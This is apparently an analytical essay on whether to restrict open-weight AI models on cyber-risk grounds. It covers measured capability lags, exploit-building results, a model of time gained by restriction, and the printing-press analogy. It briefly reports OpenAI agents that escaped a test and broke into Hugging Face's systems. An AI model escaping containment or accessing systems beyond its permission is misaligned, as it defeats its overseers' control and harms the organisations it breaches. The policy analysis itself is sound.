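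Another Irregular finding makes high scores for finding flaws harder to interpret. The researchers put flaws into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec reports that code the model reproduced from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined, though in some of these the model had already found the flaw. A model that has memorized the original program can detect what the testers changed, but this would not help it find a flaw that was already in the original.

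Zhipu's list of real discoveries partly resolves that doubt. The company documented 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It rated more than 1,000 of them high or critical, and some were in Linux, which runs most of the internet's servers.

Even when AI models find many possible flaws, somebody has to check each one and fix those that are real. The technology company noze points out in *GLM-5.3* (2026) that 759 crashes in the paper that introduced CyberGym led to only nine confirmed flaws. An attacker can concentrate on the most promising results and ignore the rest, but the volunteers who maintain an open-source project have to work out which reports are real. More powerful searches could therefore overwhelm them before making their software safer.

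### Attacks since these models appeared

In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. An agent is a program built around a model, and an open-source agent can use a closed model, so the attack may not have involved an open-weight one. Axios also does not give the extent of the damage, so the case provides little evidence about how much open weights help attackers.

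By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but not strong evidence, because a month is a short time and attackers who run a model privately leave no record with its developer. Victims may also know that someone broke in but not which model helped.

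Later that month, people in the industry gave the name "Black October" to a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert reconsidered his position because of them. He thought the cyber risks of AI were starting to materialise and noted reports that emergency security teams were under strain. But he took the strain as a sign that the system was working, since more people were trying to repair the internet's software.

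Black October does not show whether open weights help attackers or defenders more, because a disclosure can mean that defenders found a flaw first, and closed models can find flaws too. If disclosures rose and successful attacks then fell, that would suggest that defenders were winning. If attacks rose as well, researchers would need to find out how many came from people using open models.

### Helping defenders without publishing the weights

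Anthropic tried another approach with Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026 and gave selected organisations access to its model Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software and had a head start before attackers got similarly capable models. This is good evidence that a developer can help defenders on a large scale without releasing a model to the public. How much the project improved security depends on how many of the flaws the software makers fixed and how many of their customers installed the fixes.

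A head start is also temporary. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability, and GLM-5.3's weights became public less than six months after Glasswing began. The programme most helped organisations that could use those months to find flaws and to write and distribute patches.

OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Zhipu criticised this kind of restricted access when it launched GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report its argument that advanced defensive tools should go to open-source developers and smaller security teams, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. The argument has some merit. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that advanced models such as Mythos are often costly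 and hard to get access to. A large bank can handle the cost and the access requirements more easily than a town council or a volunteer whose code runs inside the bank's software. Defenders outside the United States also depend on an American company, and sometimes the US government, to admit them.

Public weights would reach all of these people, at least in principle, but many of them could not run a model the size of GLM-5.3 or would lack the staff to act on its results. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes OpenVuln, a Zhipu service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities. Zhipu also lets open-source maintainers have a GLM model scan their projects. Maintainers don't need the weights for either offer. A closed provider could do the same for small projects without releasing its model, and could pay people to check the results.

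A hosted service is less suitable for defenders who can't send confidential data to another company, or whose legitimate work looks like an attack. Hugging Face had the second problem in the summer of 2026, when it tried to investigate a break-in to its systems by OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test. Safeguards stopped the leading American models from helping, so Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead, as Axios reports.

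Even a well-known AI company like Hugging Face can find closed models unavailable when it needs them for defence. But it managed with an open model that was already public and less capable than the best closed ones, so the case supports having good open models more than it supports publishing each new one as soon as it is ready. Closed providers could reduce the problem by approving emergency security teams in advance, though this would not help an organisation that didn't think to apply until after a break-in.

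## How fast capabilities spread and how much time restriction buys

The head start Anthropic gave defenders by withholding Mythos Preview lasted less than six months, until Zhipu published a comparable model. The fifth premise of the argument for restriction is that governments can give defenders enough extra time to matter. How much time they can add depends on how quickly open models would catch up without restrictions, and on who would publish next if one developer could not.

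### Measuring the lag

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Researchers measure it by testing an open model, finding an earlier closed model that did about as well, and counting the months between the two releases.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measures this lag for hacking. AISI used 70 short tasks, ranging from some a data analyst might manage to others that require ten years of security experience, and simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step. On the short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for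 open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI trusts its results from the simulated networks less than those from the short tasks, because it has fewer networks and can't always tell why a model gets stuck. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

CAISI, the American testing centre, combines many tests into one score. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model from the pattern of successes and failures. This allows comparison between models that did not all take the same tests. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if a weaker model would solve half the tasks, the stronger one would solve about 91%. CAISI had earlier used its combined score on DeepSeek's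 V4 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, keeps a similar index of general ability. Barry based the estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* on an index of hacking ability alone. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days open models took to reach scores closed models had already achieved. The newest measurement of hacking ability is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published in December 2026.

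| Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | General | About 8 months | CAISI, as reported by Digital Watch |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months | CAISI |
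| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Best open models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | Attacks on simulated networks | About 5 months | AISI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days | Raschka |

The estimates differ partly because they rely on different tests. On a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and the closed Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. That test shows no lag, because both models are near the top of the scale. On a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Developers can't train a model on a test they have never seen, so the private test is probably the better guide. Zhipu itself had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7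 and Opus 4.8, citing standard coding tests.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks for models of all dates, because each benchmark suits the models of its time. New models all score high on an old test, so open models' lag behind closed ones looks shorter than it is.

Predictions made before any outside testing are even less reliable. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, analysts thought it could narrow the gap to "weeks". This was wrong for hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target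 in 41 exploit-building tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. The testers could run only a few of their usual tests on K3, so its overall score is less certain than the other models' scores.

Three months later Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model from June. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that K3.1 Pro completed a full attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two of ten. Each successful attack cost about $42. Neither model broke into AISI's most difficult network, although two newer OpenAI models had.

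AISI concluded that the lag between open and closed models has broadly held while open models have become more capable. So a steady lag doesn't limit what attackers can eventually download. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models will probably match today's best closed ones in 2027.

The lag for hacking was roughly four to seven months in 2026. AISI warns against applying its figures to other abilities, and the lag in biology may be quite different.

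### What makes capabilities spread

Capabilities would spread even if no developer shared anything. Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). As chips get cheaper and training methods get more efficient, the cost of training a model to a given level falls. More developers can then afford that level, but those who could already afford it can train something better for the same money, so the biggest investors tend to reach new abilities first.

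If this cost fell by two-thirds each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget could match today's leading model in about two years. By then, the leader could afford the equivalent of ten times as much training.

The real lag is months, so more efficient training can't be the whole explanation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150, which is within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used only about an eleventh as much computation in training. At the rate in the example, six months would have cut the computation needed by only about 40%. The estimate of GPT-5's training computation is speculative, but it would have to be far too high for ordinary efficiency gains to account for the difference.

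Distillation may account for some of the rest, but it may also leave gaps in what a model can do. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was weak at building exploits. This would make sense if the teacher model refused to write exploits, because the student would have had few examples to train on. But Moonshot has denied covertly distilling Anthropic's model, and there may be another reason for K3's weakness.

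Capabilities also spread through published methods. When DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also described how it had trained the model, so other developers could use the same approach without repeating the research. Engineers who change employers take unpublished methods with them, which no rule about weights would prevent.

Open weights also give later developers a starting point. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is the original K3 with much more computing used in the later stages of training. Moonshot did not have to repeat the work that accounts for most of a new model's cost. Another well-funded group could try the same with the K3 weights, which have been public since July. Restricting future releases would not stop people from improving the models they already have.

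Once a model is public, the cost of running it determines how many people can use it. AISI paid about $85 for one long attempt at the simulated attack with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It estimated the cost at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, though V4 Pro did not get as far. These are prices for hosted use, not for running a model privately.

### What restricting one developer gains

Let *t1* be the month in which a developer would publish a dangerous model, and *t2* the later month in which an unrestricted rival would publish an equally capable one. If a restriction delays the first developer by *r* months, attackers get the capability at *t1 + r* or at *t2*, whichever is sooner. So:

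*time gained = the smaller of r and t2 − t1*

Suppose the first developer would publish in month 5 and the rival in month 7, and defences will be ready in month 9. Without a restriction, attackers have the model for four months before the defences are ready. A one-month delay reduces this to three months, and a two-month delay reduces it to two. Permanently banning the first developer from publishing achieves no more than the two-month delay, because the rival still publishes in month 7.

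| What happens | First public release | Defences ready | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| First developer delayed by one month | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| First developer banned permanently | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| First developer banned, but defences take two months longer | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| Rival delayed until month 10, first developer free to publish | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| First developer banned and rival delayed until month 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 |

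The last two rows show why rules that bind only some developers can fall short. Slowing the rival does not reduce the exposure if the first developer can still publish, but slowing the rival and also banning the first developer from publishing eliminates it.

Restricting one developer gains no time if its rival publishes first. American developers of open-weight models were in roughly that position in December 2026. Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind. Judging by those scores, attackers would have lost little if Ergo had been withdrawn, because they could still have used K3.1 Pro. A ban on American releases would gain more time if it stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from publishing their best models, but both already choose to keep those closed.

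The formula assumes the two models are equally useful to attackers. If the rival's model is weaker, or needs hardware that few people have, the ban keeps some capability out of attackers' reach for longer than *t2 − t1*. The formula also assumes the rival's release date doesn't depend on the first developer's. A rival that planned to build on the first developer's weights would be slower without them, so the ban would gain more time than *t2 − t1*. If the rival instead saw a chance to win customers, it might release sooner, and the ban would gain less time.

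Two months is a small gain, but if restrictions delayed the public release of each new level of ability by that long, defenders would have two extra months of warning every time. The drawbacks of restriction would also recur, and in some fields the extra warning might be too short to use.

### What to do with the time

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at CSET, calls the interval between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that as training gets cheaper, more people can build a given model, so stopping its spread would take increasingly intrusive controls. She recommends that governments assume the model will spread and use the buffer to prepare.

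Even without a ban, open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, because the companies with the best models mostly keep them closed for commercial reasons. AISI describes this lag as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed systems. Defenders without that access get advance warning but can't use those systems to prepare. Any warning depends on the closed developer testing its model properly and disclosing what it found.

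Whether four to seven months is enough depends on the defence. A browser maker can fix many flaws in that time, but an open model can sometimes exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 used patches that had not yet reached Firefox users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Rarely patched equipment needs far more than a few months, and even the first Covid vaccine took more than seven months to be authorised. Most preparation against biological threats therefore has to start before any model shows the dangerous ability, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

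In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly against relying on restriction. They use "nonproliferation" to mean limiting who can obtain powerful AI, whether through licences, export controls or bans on open weights. They think nonproliferation will get harder to enforce as the knowledge spreads and costs fall, and that it would concentrate AI in a few companies, whose failures would then affect everyone. They prefer resilience, making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm regardless of who has the technology. Email filters, for instance, can stop a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it.

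Resilience has an important advantage over restriction because it still works after a model leaks or a rival publishes a similar one. A government that relies on keeping a capability secret might have no other defenses in place when the secret gets out.

But Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in the essay that new technologies take decades to change society, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They note that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because they first had to reorganise production around it. Defenders are often slow-moving organisations too. A hospital needs budgets, approvals and trained staff before it can adopt an AI security tool, while a small criminal group needs none of these. If institutions take decades to adapt, a buffer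 of a few months will not make them resilient.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this is a reason to start early, and that a temporary restriction would not speed up the hospital either. That seems right for general improvements in security. The case for a restriction is stronger when defenders have one specific job, such as fixing a known class of flaws in widely used software, and a rival is unlikely to publish a comparable model before they finish.

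Restriction can also delay work on resilience. Some defenders depend on open models, as Hugging Face did after its break-in, and some organisations may put off repairs until attackers have the capability. In the fourth row of the table, a ban delays both the release and the defences by two months, so the exposure stays the same. Governments that restrict a model to gain time would therefore need to give defenders access to it and press them to use that time.

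### Whether restriction moves use out of sight

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that restriction could make matters worse. He says people who lose legal access to open models will get AI through informal channels or from providers outside Western regulation, moving activity from places that authorities can partly audit to places where they see very little. He makes an exception for restrictions that come with a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service, which he thinks would keep more users within reach of oversight.

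The idea is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. Gomes cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The case shows that people evade hardware controls, but not how much they smuggle compared with how much trade the controls prevent, or whether users of a restricted model would behave the same way. Evasion could well be easier with models, since a smuggler can copy weights at almost no cost but has to ship every chip.

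Gomes also points to programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which let people run open models on their own computers, where no provider monitors their use. But people already use these programs while the models are legal. This is evidence of how little supervision open models get without a restriction, so it supports the case for restriction at least as well as the case against it.

His third piece of evidence is a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner. In 69% of organisations, the leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This is the closest of the three to what Gomes predicts, because a ban led people to hide their use. But many public AI tools are hosted services, so the provider can still monitor use that employees hide from their employer. The behaviour of employees who want a convenient tool may also be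 a poor guide to how attackers would behave.

The displacement argument depends on how much supervision people had before the restriction. People who run a downloaded model in private have none to lose, but those who use an open model through an American hosting company may have some, and would lose it by moving to a foreign host that checks nothing. Displacement is therefore a stronger objection to bans on hosting or using foreign models than to a rule that stops a dangerous model from being published. Gomes separately worries about dependence on foreign suppliers in countries that cannot train their own models.

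### Whether rivals will keep publishing

Most of the best open models are Chinese, so how much time an American restriction could gain depends heavily on what China does. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance openness and control. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which some observers took as a firm commitment to open weights. In the same speech, he also called for ensuring that AI is secure and controllable, and for better measures against loss of control.

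Webster points out that the Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. It allowed DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 to be released, so officials presumably did not consider them an unacceptable risk. Open releases have brought Chinese companies attention, investment and users around the world, and they put pressure on American rivals' prices.

Some observers expect the Communist Party to close the models once dissidents can use them. Webster doubts this, because the most capable models need expensive hardware, and people who want to reach a large Chinese audience have to use platforms that check identities and monitor what they say. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger. After he wrote, the government did not stop the release of the weights of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though both are much better at hacking.

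Chinese developers may also restrain themselves. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot described measuring and deliberately reducing the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights. It is unclear how much this achieved, since in AISI's tests the model still matched Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks and refused none of the hacking tasks. Still, Moonshot evidently accepts that a developer should sometimes hold back an ability, which gives governments a starting point if they seek a common rule.

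If China restricted its most capable models, *t2* would move back by months or perhaps years, and an American restriction would gain much more time. A Chinese restriction would likewise gain more if the United States also restricted its models. Amodei's condition that mandatory testing must include China follows from this dependence. The same dependence weakens his proposal, because neither government has much reason to bind its own developers unless the other does.

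The United States can also try to delay Chinese releases by limiting access to chips. Gomes notes that export controls leave a gap, because developers can rent computing power from cloud companies instead. A US rule of November 2026 deals with such remote use.

With fewer chips, Chinese developers might take longer between major releases, and the lag grows between releases. Suppose a new open model is five months behind on the day it comes out, and nobody else publishes a better one. The lag peaks at 11 months if its successor takes six months, and at 17 months if it takes a year, which leaves time for defences that wouldn't be possible with a shorter lag.

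Past experience suggests caution about how much chip limits can do. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, yet Chinese open models are only months behind. The lag might have been shorter without the existing controls, but nobody can observe that. Developers can also respond to chip limits by training more efficiently or using Chinese chips.

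A shortage of chips may encourage open releases. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days of launching Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, so Moonshot can spread it much further than its own hardware would allow. Webster makes a similar point about Chinese start-ups, which struggle to serve users and train new models at the same time. Chip limits could therefore lead Chinese developers to finish fewer strong models but give them more reason to publish those models.

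## The printing-press analogy and its rivals

Some opponents of restriction base their case more on earlier governments' attempts to hold back technologies that spread knowledge than on how many months restriction would gain. In June 2026 at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, Yann LeCun argued that the printing press brought mass literacy, the Enlightenment and the end of feudalism even though the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire tried to resist it. He sees language models as the same kind of technology, and French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* quotes him calling anyone who would block them out of fear "a medieval obscurantist". At the United Nations' Open Source Week, he also compared limiting access to AI on security grounds to limiting the use of the press in the fifteenth century.

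LeCun also applies the comparison to closed models. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that he used it against the US government's decision to block foreigners from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said. If the aim is to spread knowledge, a closed model that everyone may use achieves much of it, just as a library spreads knowledge without giving every reader a press. LeCun also wants open weights to keep a few companies from controlling what everybody reads, but that is a separate argument about power.

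The analogy has four premises:

1. The printing press spread knowledge and did great good.
2. Authorities restricted it in the name of order.
3. Their restrictions did more harm than good.
4. AI models resemble the press in the respects that made those restrictions harmful.

### What the press did

Printing spread knowledge. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) reports that the price of books fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. It also found that European cities with a press by 1500 grew 60% faster over the next century than similar cities without one, although the cities with presses had grown no faster before printing arrived.

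Printers might have chosen promising cities, so Dittmar also used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg set up the first press. Most early printers had learned the trade from Gutenberg's circle, and cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press early. Before printing, distance from Mainz had no significant connection with growth. The estimated effect of printing on growth was even larger with this method. Ports gained most, probably because printed manuals taught merchants bookkeeping and how to calculate interest and exchange rates. In other cities the advantage was small and not statistically significant. The result for ports is based on only 45 ports, 16 of which had early presses.

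The study is good evidence of what a city lost by going without printing. But Dittmar did not compare cities that restricted printing with cities that didn't, and he notes that governments and guilds hardly regulated it in the first decades. He attributes its uneven spread partly to cost and secrecy. Printers needed a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony to cast good type, and the first known published instructions date from 1540. A trade secret therefore probably slowed the early spread of printing more than any law did.

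LeCun acknowledges that printing also did harm. In a 2024 podcast interview with Lex Fridman, *Why the Ottoman empire banned the printing press*, he said it led to 200 years of religious conflict in Europe because people who read the Bible for themselves began to disagree with their priests. He doubts anyone today would call the press harmful overall.

The witch trials are a closer precedent for the harm that worries supporters of restriction. European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft between 1450 and 1750 and executed about half of them. In 1487 the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published *Malleus maleficarum*, which combined a theory of witchcraft with instructions for interrogating and convicting suspects. Printers had issued another 13 editions by 1520. Across 553 cities in central Europe, a city's odds of holding its first witch trial were about 30% higher when roughly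 three editions had come out in the previous ten years than when only one had. The link is modest, and printers may partly have been responding to an existing demand for persecution.

Censors would probably have licensed Kramer's *Malleus*, though, since its readers included magistrates and it carried a papal bull and an endorsement from Cologne's theologians. Although printing was beneficial overall, stopping this one book might still have been worthwhile, because Europe could have had the bookkeeping manuals without it. Likewise, the safety case for restricting AI applies only to models with dangerous abilities.

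### Whether the Ottomans banned printing

LeCun told Fridman that the Ottoman Empire banned printing in Arabic for 200 years. He had assumed its rulers wanted to protect their power and religious dogma, but the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI told him the ban also protected a powerful guild of calligraphers.

The Ottoman ban on printing may never have existed. Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023) quotes the historian Kathryn Schwartz, who concluded in a 2017 article that the available sources do not support the idea. According to Blair (2023), a historian who taught Schwartz, earlier writers had mentioned four bans, but Schwartz could find only two decrees about printing, both favourable to it. In 1588 Sultan Murad III forbade interference with European merchants selling Arabic books. In 1727 Sultan Ahmed III authorised İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam,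 to print books in Istanbul.

Schwartz traced the story of an Ottoman ban on printing to a French book of 1584 by André Thevet, who knew no Arabic and gave no evidence. Thevet dated the first ban to 1483. Leber points out in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople* that the sultan accepted a printed geography book from Florence as a gift that year, and that Jewish immigrants set up a press in Istanbul ten years later. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* also calls the stories of bans unfounded.

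Leber thinks few Ottoman Muslims wanted printed books, and that imports were enough for those who did. The delay after the sultan permitted printing in 1727 fits this explanation. If a ban had been holding back eager printers, many should have started work then, but Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, dates the real beginning of Turkish and Arabic printing in the empire to the nineteenth century.

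Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, also doubt the famous decree but believe there was a real restriction on Arabic script. Jews and Armenians printed in their own alphabets inside the empire, while Arabic-script books came from abroad until the eighteenth century. The 1727 decree also compared printing to a bride who would be unveiled and never hidden again, which sounds like the end of a prohibition. But Müteferrika printed the decree in his first book to promote his press, so its flattering language is weak evidence. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes tax receipts printed in Arabic script from wooden blocks in the 1690s. If the government ordered them, it had no objection in principle to printing in Arabic script, but they may have been forgeries.

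Coşgel and colleagues explain the restriction by the rulers' interests. In their model, a ruler's revenue from a new technology is proportional to:

*θe^(γθ)*

Here θ is how productively society uses the technology, where 1 means no use at all. γ measures how that use affects the ruler's legitimacy, and therefore how willingly people pay taxes. If γ is negative, wider use increases what the ruler can tax but makes people less willing to pay. Revenue is highest when θ equals −1/γ, provided this value lies between 1 and the highest possible θ. Suppose full use of the press would triple output, so that θ could rise to 3.

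| Loss of legitimacy | Ruler's best policy | Effect on revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Slight (γ = −0.2) | Allow full use | Doubles, compared with a ban |
| Moderate (γ = −0.5) | Allow some uses, up to θ = 2 | Rises by 21%, compared with 10% under full use |
| Severe (γ = −1.2) | Ban it | Full use would have cut it by 73% |

The sultans relied on religious scholars to persuade people to obey and pay taxes, and those scholars drew their authority from teaching in person. Cheap books threatened that authority. The same rulers quickly adopted gunpowder, which did not threaten it. European rulers already depended less on the Church for legitimacy, so they had less reason to stop printers.

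This explanation partly supports LeCun, because it shows how a government could restrict a useful technology to protect its own position while claiming to protect order. It does not show that everyone who proposes a restriction has such a motive, or that a restriction with a selfish motive always does harm.

Opposition from calligraphers is a less convincing explanation. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, found that religious scholars edited and proofread books for the Ottoman presses and sometimes ran them, while calligraphers helped with the design. This evidence comes from after 1727, so it cannot show what calligraphers wanted in 1500, but it does show that they could gain from printing as well as lose.

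Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* argues that the late spread of printing was one way Ottoman rule held back education in the long run. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because low literacy reduces demand for books and a shortage of books keeps literacy low. If there was no ban, the Ottoman case is evidence about the harm of lacking a technology, not of prohibiting it. The restriction historians can document is narrower than the one LeCun describes. Müteferrika's permission to print excluded works on Islamic law and theology but allowed other subjects.

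### Licensing in England

England is a better test because its government clearly restricted printing. In *Understanding technology regulation through history*, Cinar (2025) traces English press law from the late fifteenth century to the early eighteenth, a period in which the authorities first supported printing and then constrained it more and more. Harvey (2005), in *Law and the Regulation of Communications Technologies*, describes the turn from support to restriction. An Act of 1534 protected English printers and bookbinders from foreign competition, but a royal proclamation of 1538 required books in English to be approved before printing. In 1557 a charter gave the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, control of most printing. Pre-publication licensing ended in 1695.

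The system gave the state a small number of known printers it could watch, and it protected those leading printers from competitors. Cinar found that groups needed both money and a direct stake in the technology to influence the rules. In McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI regulation* (2025), he adds that avoiding monopoly and censorship depended on involving a wider range of people. He compares the printers' influence to that of today's large technology companies.

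This is a good reason to be wary of AI rules that the leading developers help write. But Cinar argues for involving more people in regulation, not for doing without it. He also found that the authorities corrected the rules only after serious disruption. The companies that signed the July 2026 letter similarly want AI protections that respond to demonstrated harms. That approach works better when society can recover from the first harm.

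The harm done by English licensing is hard to measure. Robertson's *Censorship and Conflict in Seventeenth-Century England* describes gaps and loopholes in the system, so it suppressed less than the law allowed. Science also continued under it, and Isaac Newton's *Principia* came out in 1687 with a licence printed on its title page. But nobody can count the books that people were too frightened to write. The English case therefore supports the premise that authorities restricted the press and, to some extent, the premise that this did harm, but it does not show that every restriction was worse than none.

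### How far a model resembles a book

The analogy also depends on whether models generate knowledge or only spread it. LeCun argues that they only spread it, which would make publishing a model much like opening an excellent library. But in *On the importance of Open Source AI* he makes an exception for mathematics and coding, where he accepts that models can invent new things "a little bit". The exception matters because hacking depends heavily on coding. Someone who reads a book about hacking still has to carry out the attack, whereas a model such as GLM-5.3 can build a working attack itself.

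Readers of a book must also acquire the skill themselves. Dittmar notes that print probably did little to spread industrial techniques, which moved mainly with skilled workers. A merchant could learn arithmetic from a printed page, but a would-be printer learned to cast type from someone who already knew how. A model can give some of the same advice as a skilled worker, but it can't do the manual work, and in the Active Site trial, access to mid-2025 models did not increase the share of novices who finished the core tasks. So a model is still somewhat like a book in biology, as LeCun's remarks about bioweapons imply, but the comparison is already poor in computing.

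Print also did most of its harm slowly and by persuasion, so other writers could answer it. Even so, argument took a long time to work. The physician Johann Weyer published a famous attack on the witch trials in 1563, 76 years after Kramer's book appeared, and several of Germany's largest persecutions came later still. Argument cannot stop a program that exploits a flaw, which somebody has to repair, or a virus that is already spreading.

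Defenders of the analogy can reply that the press's opponents also thought its dangers exceptional, and that people who live through a new technology may be bad judges of it. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* quotes a sixteenth-century vicar who told his congregation, "We must root out printing or printing will root us out." As late as the seventeenth century, the English diplomat Paul Rycaut thought it debatable whether printing had done more good or mischief.

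That is a fair reason not to trust alarm on its own. But a list of mistaken warnings leaves out the ones that proved correct, and the vicar's prediction was fairly good, since printing did help to break the Catholic Church's hold on much of Europe. Most people now disagree with him because they don't regard the result as a disaster. It is hard to imagine later generations changing their minds in that way about an engineered epidemic.

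LeCun also replied at VivaTech that email brought spam and scams, and that people fixed those problems too. They could learn from each filter's failures because a single unwanted message did little damage. The same approach could work for AI-written fraud and many small cyberattacks, but it would work much less well against an attack that does enormous damage the first time.

### Open-source software

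Defenders of open weights often compare them to open-source software. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has pointed to Linux, a free operating system that replaced many commercial ones. LeCun told his UN audience that anyone starting a website in the late 1990s had to buy proprietary machines and software from companies such as Sun Microsystems. Within a few years, cheap hardware running open-source software had taken over, and he expects the same in AI.

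Open-source software succeeded largely because outsiders can read the code and improve it. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, asked how far this is true of models with public weights but private training data. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can see its cause, write a fix and send it to the maintainers, who check it and release it to everyone. Anyone who disagrees with the maintainers can develop their own version of the project, as Apple did with the open-source code underlying its operating systems.

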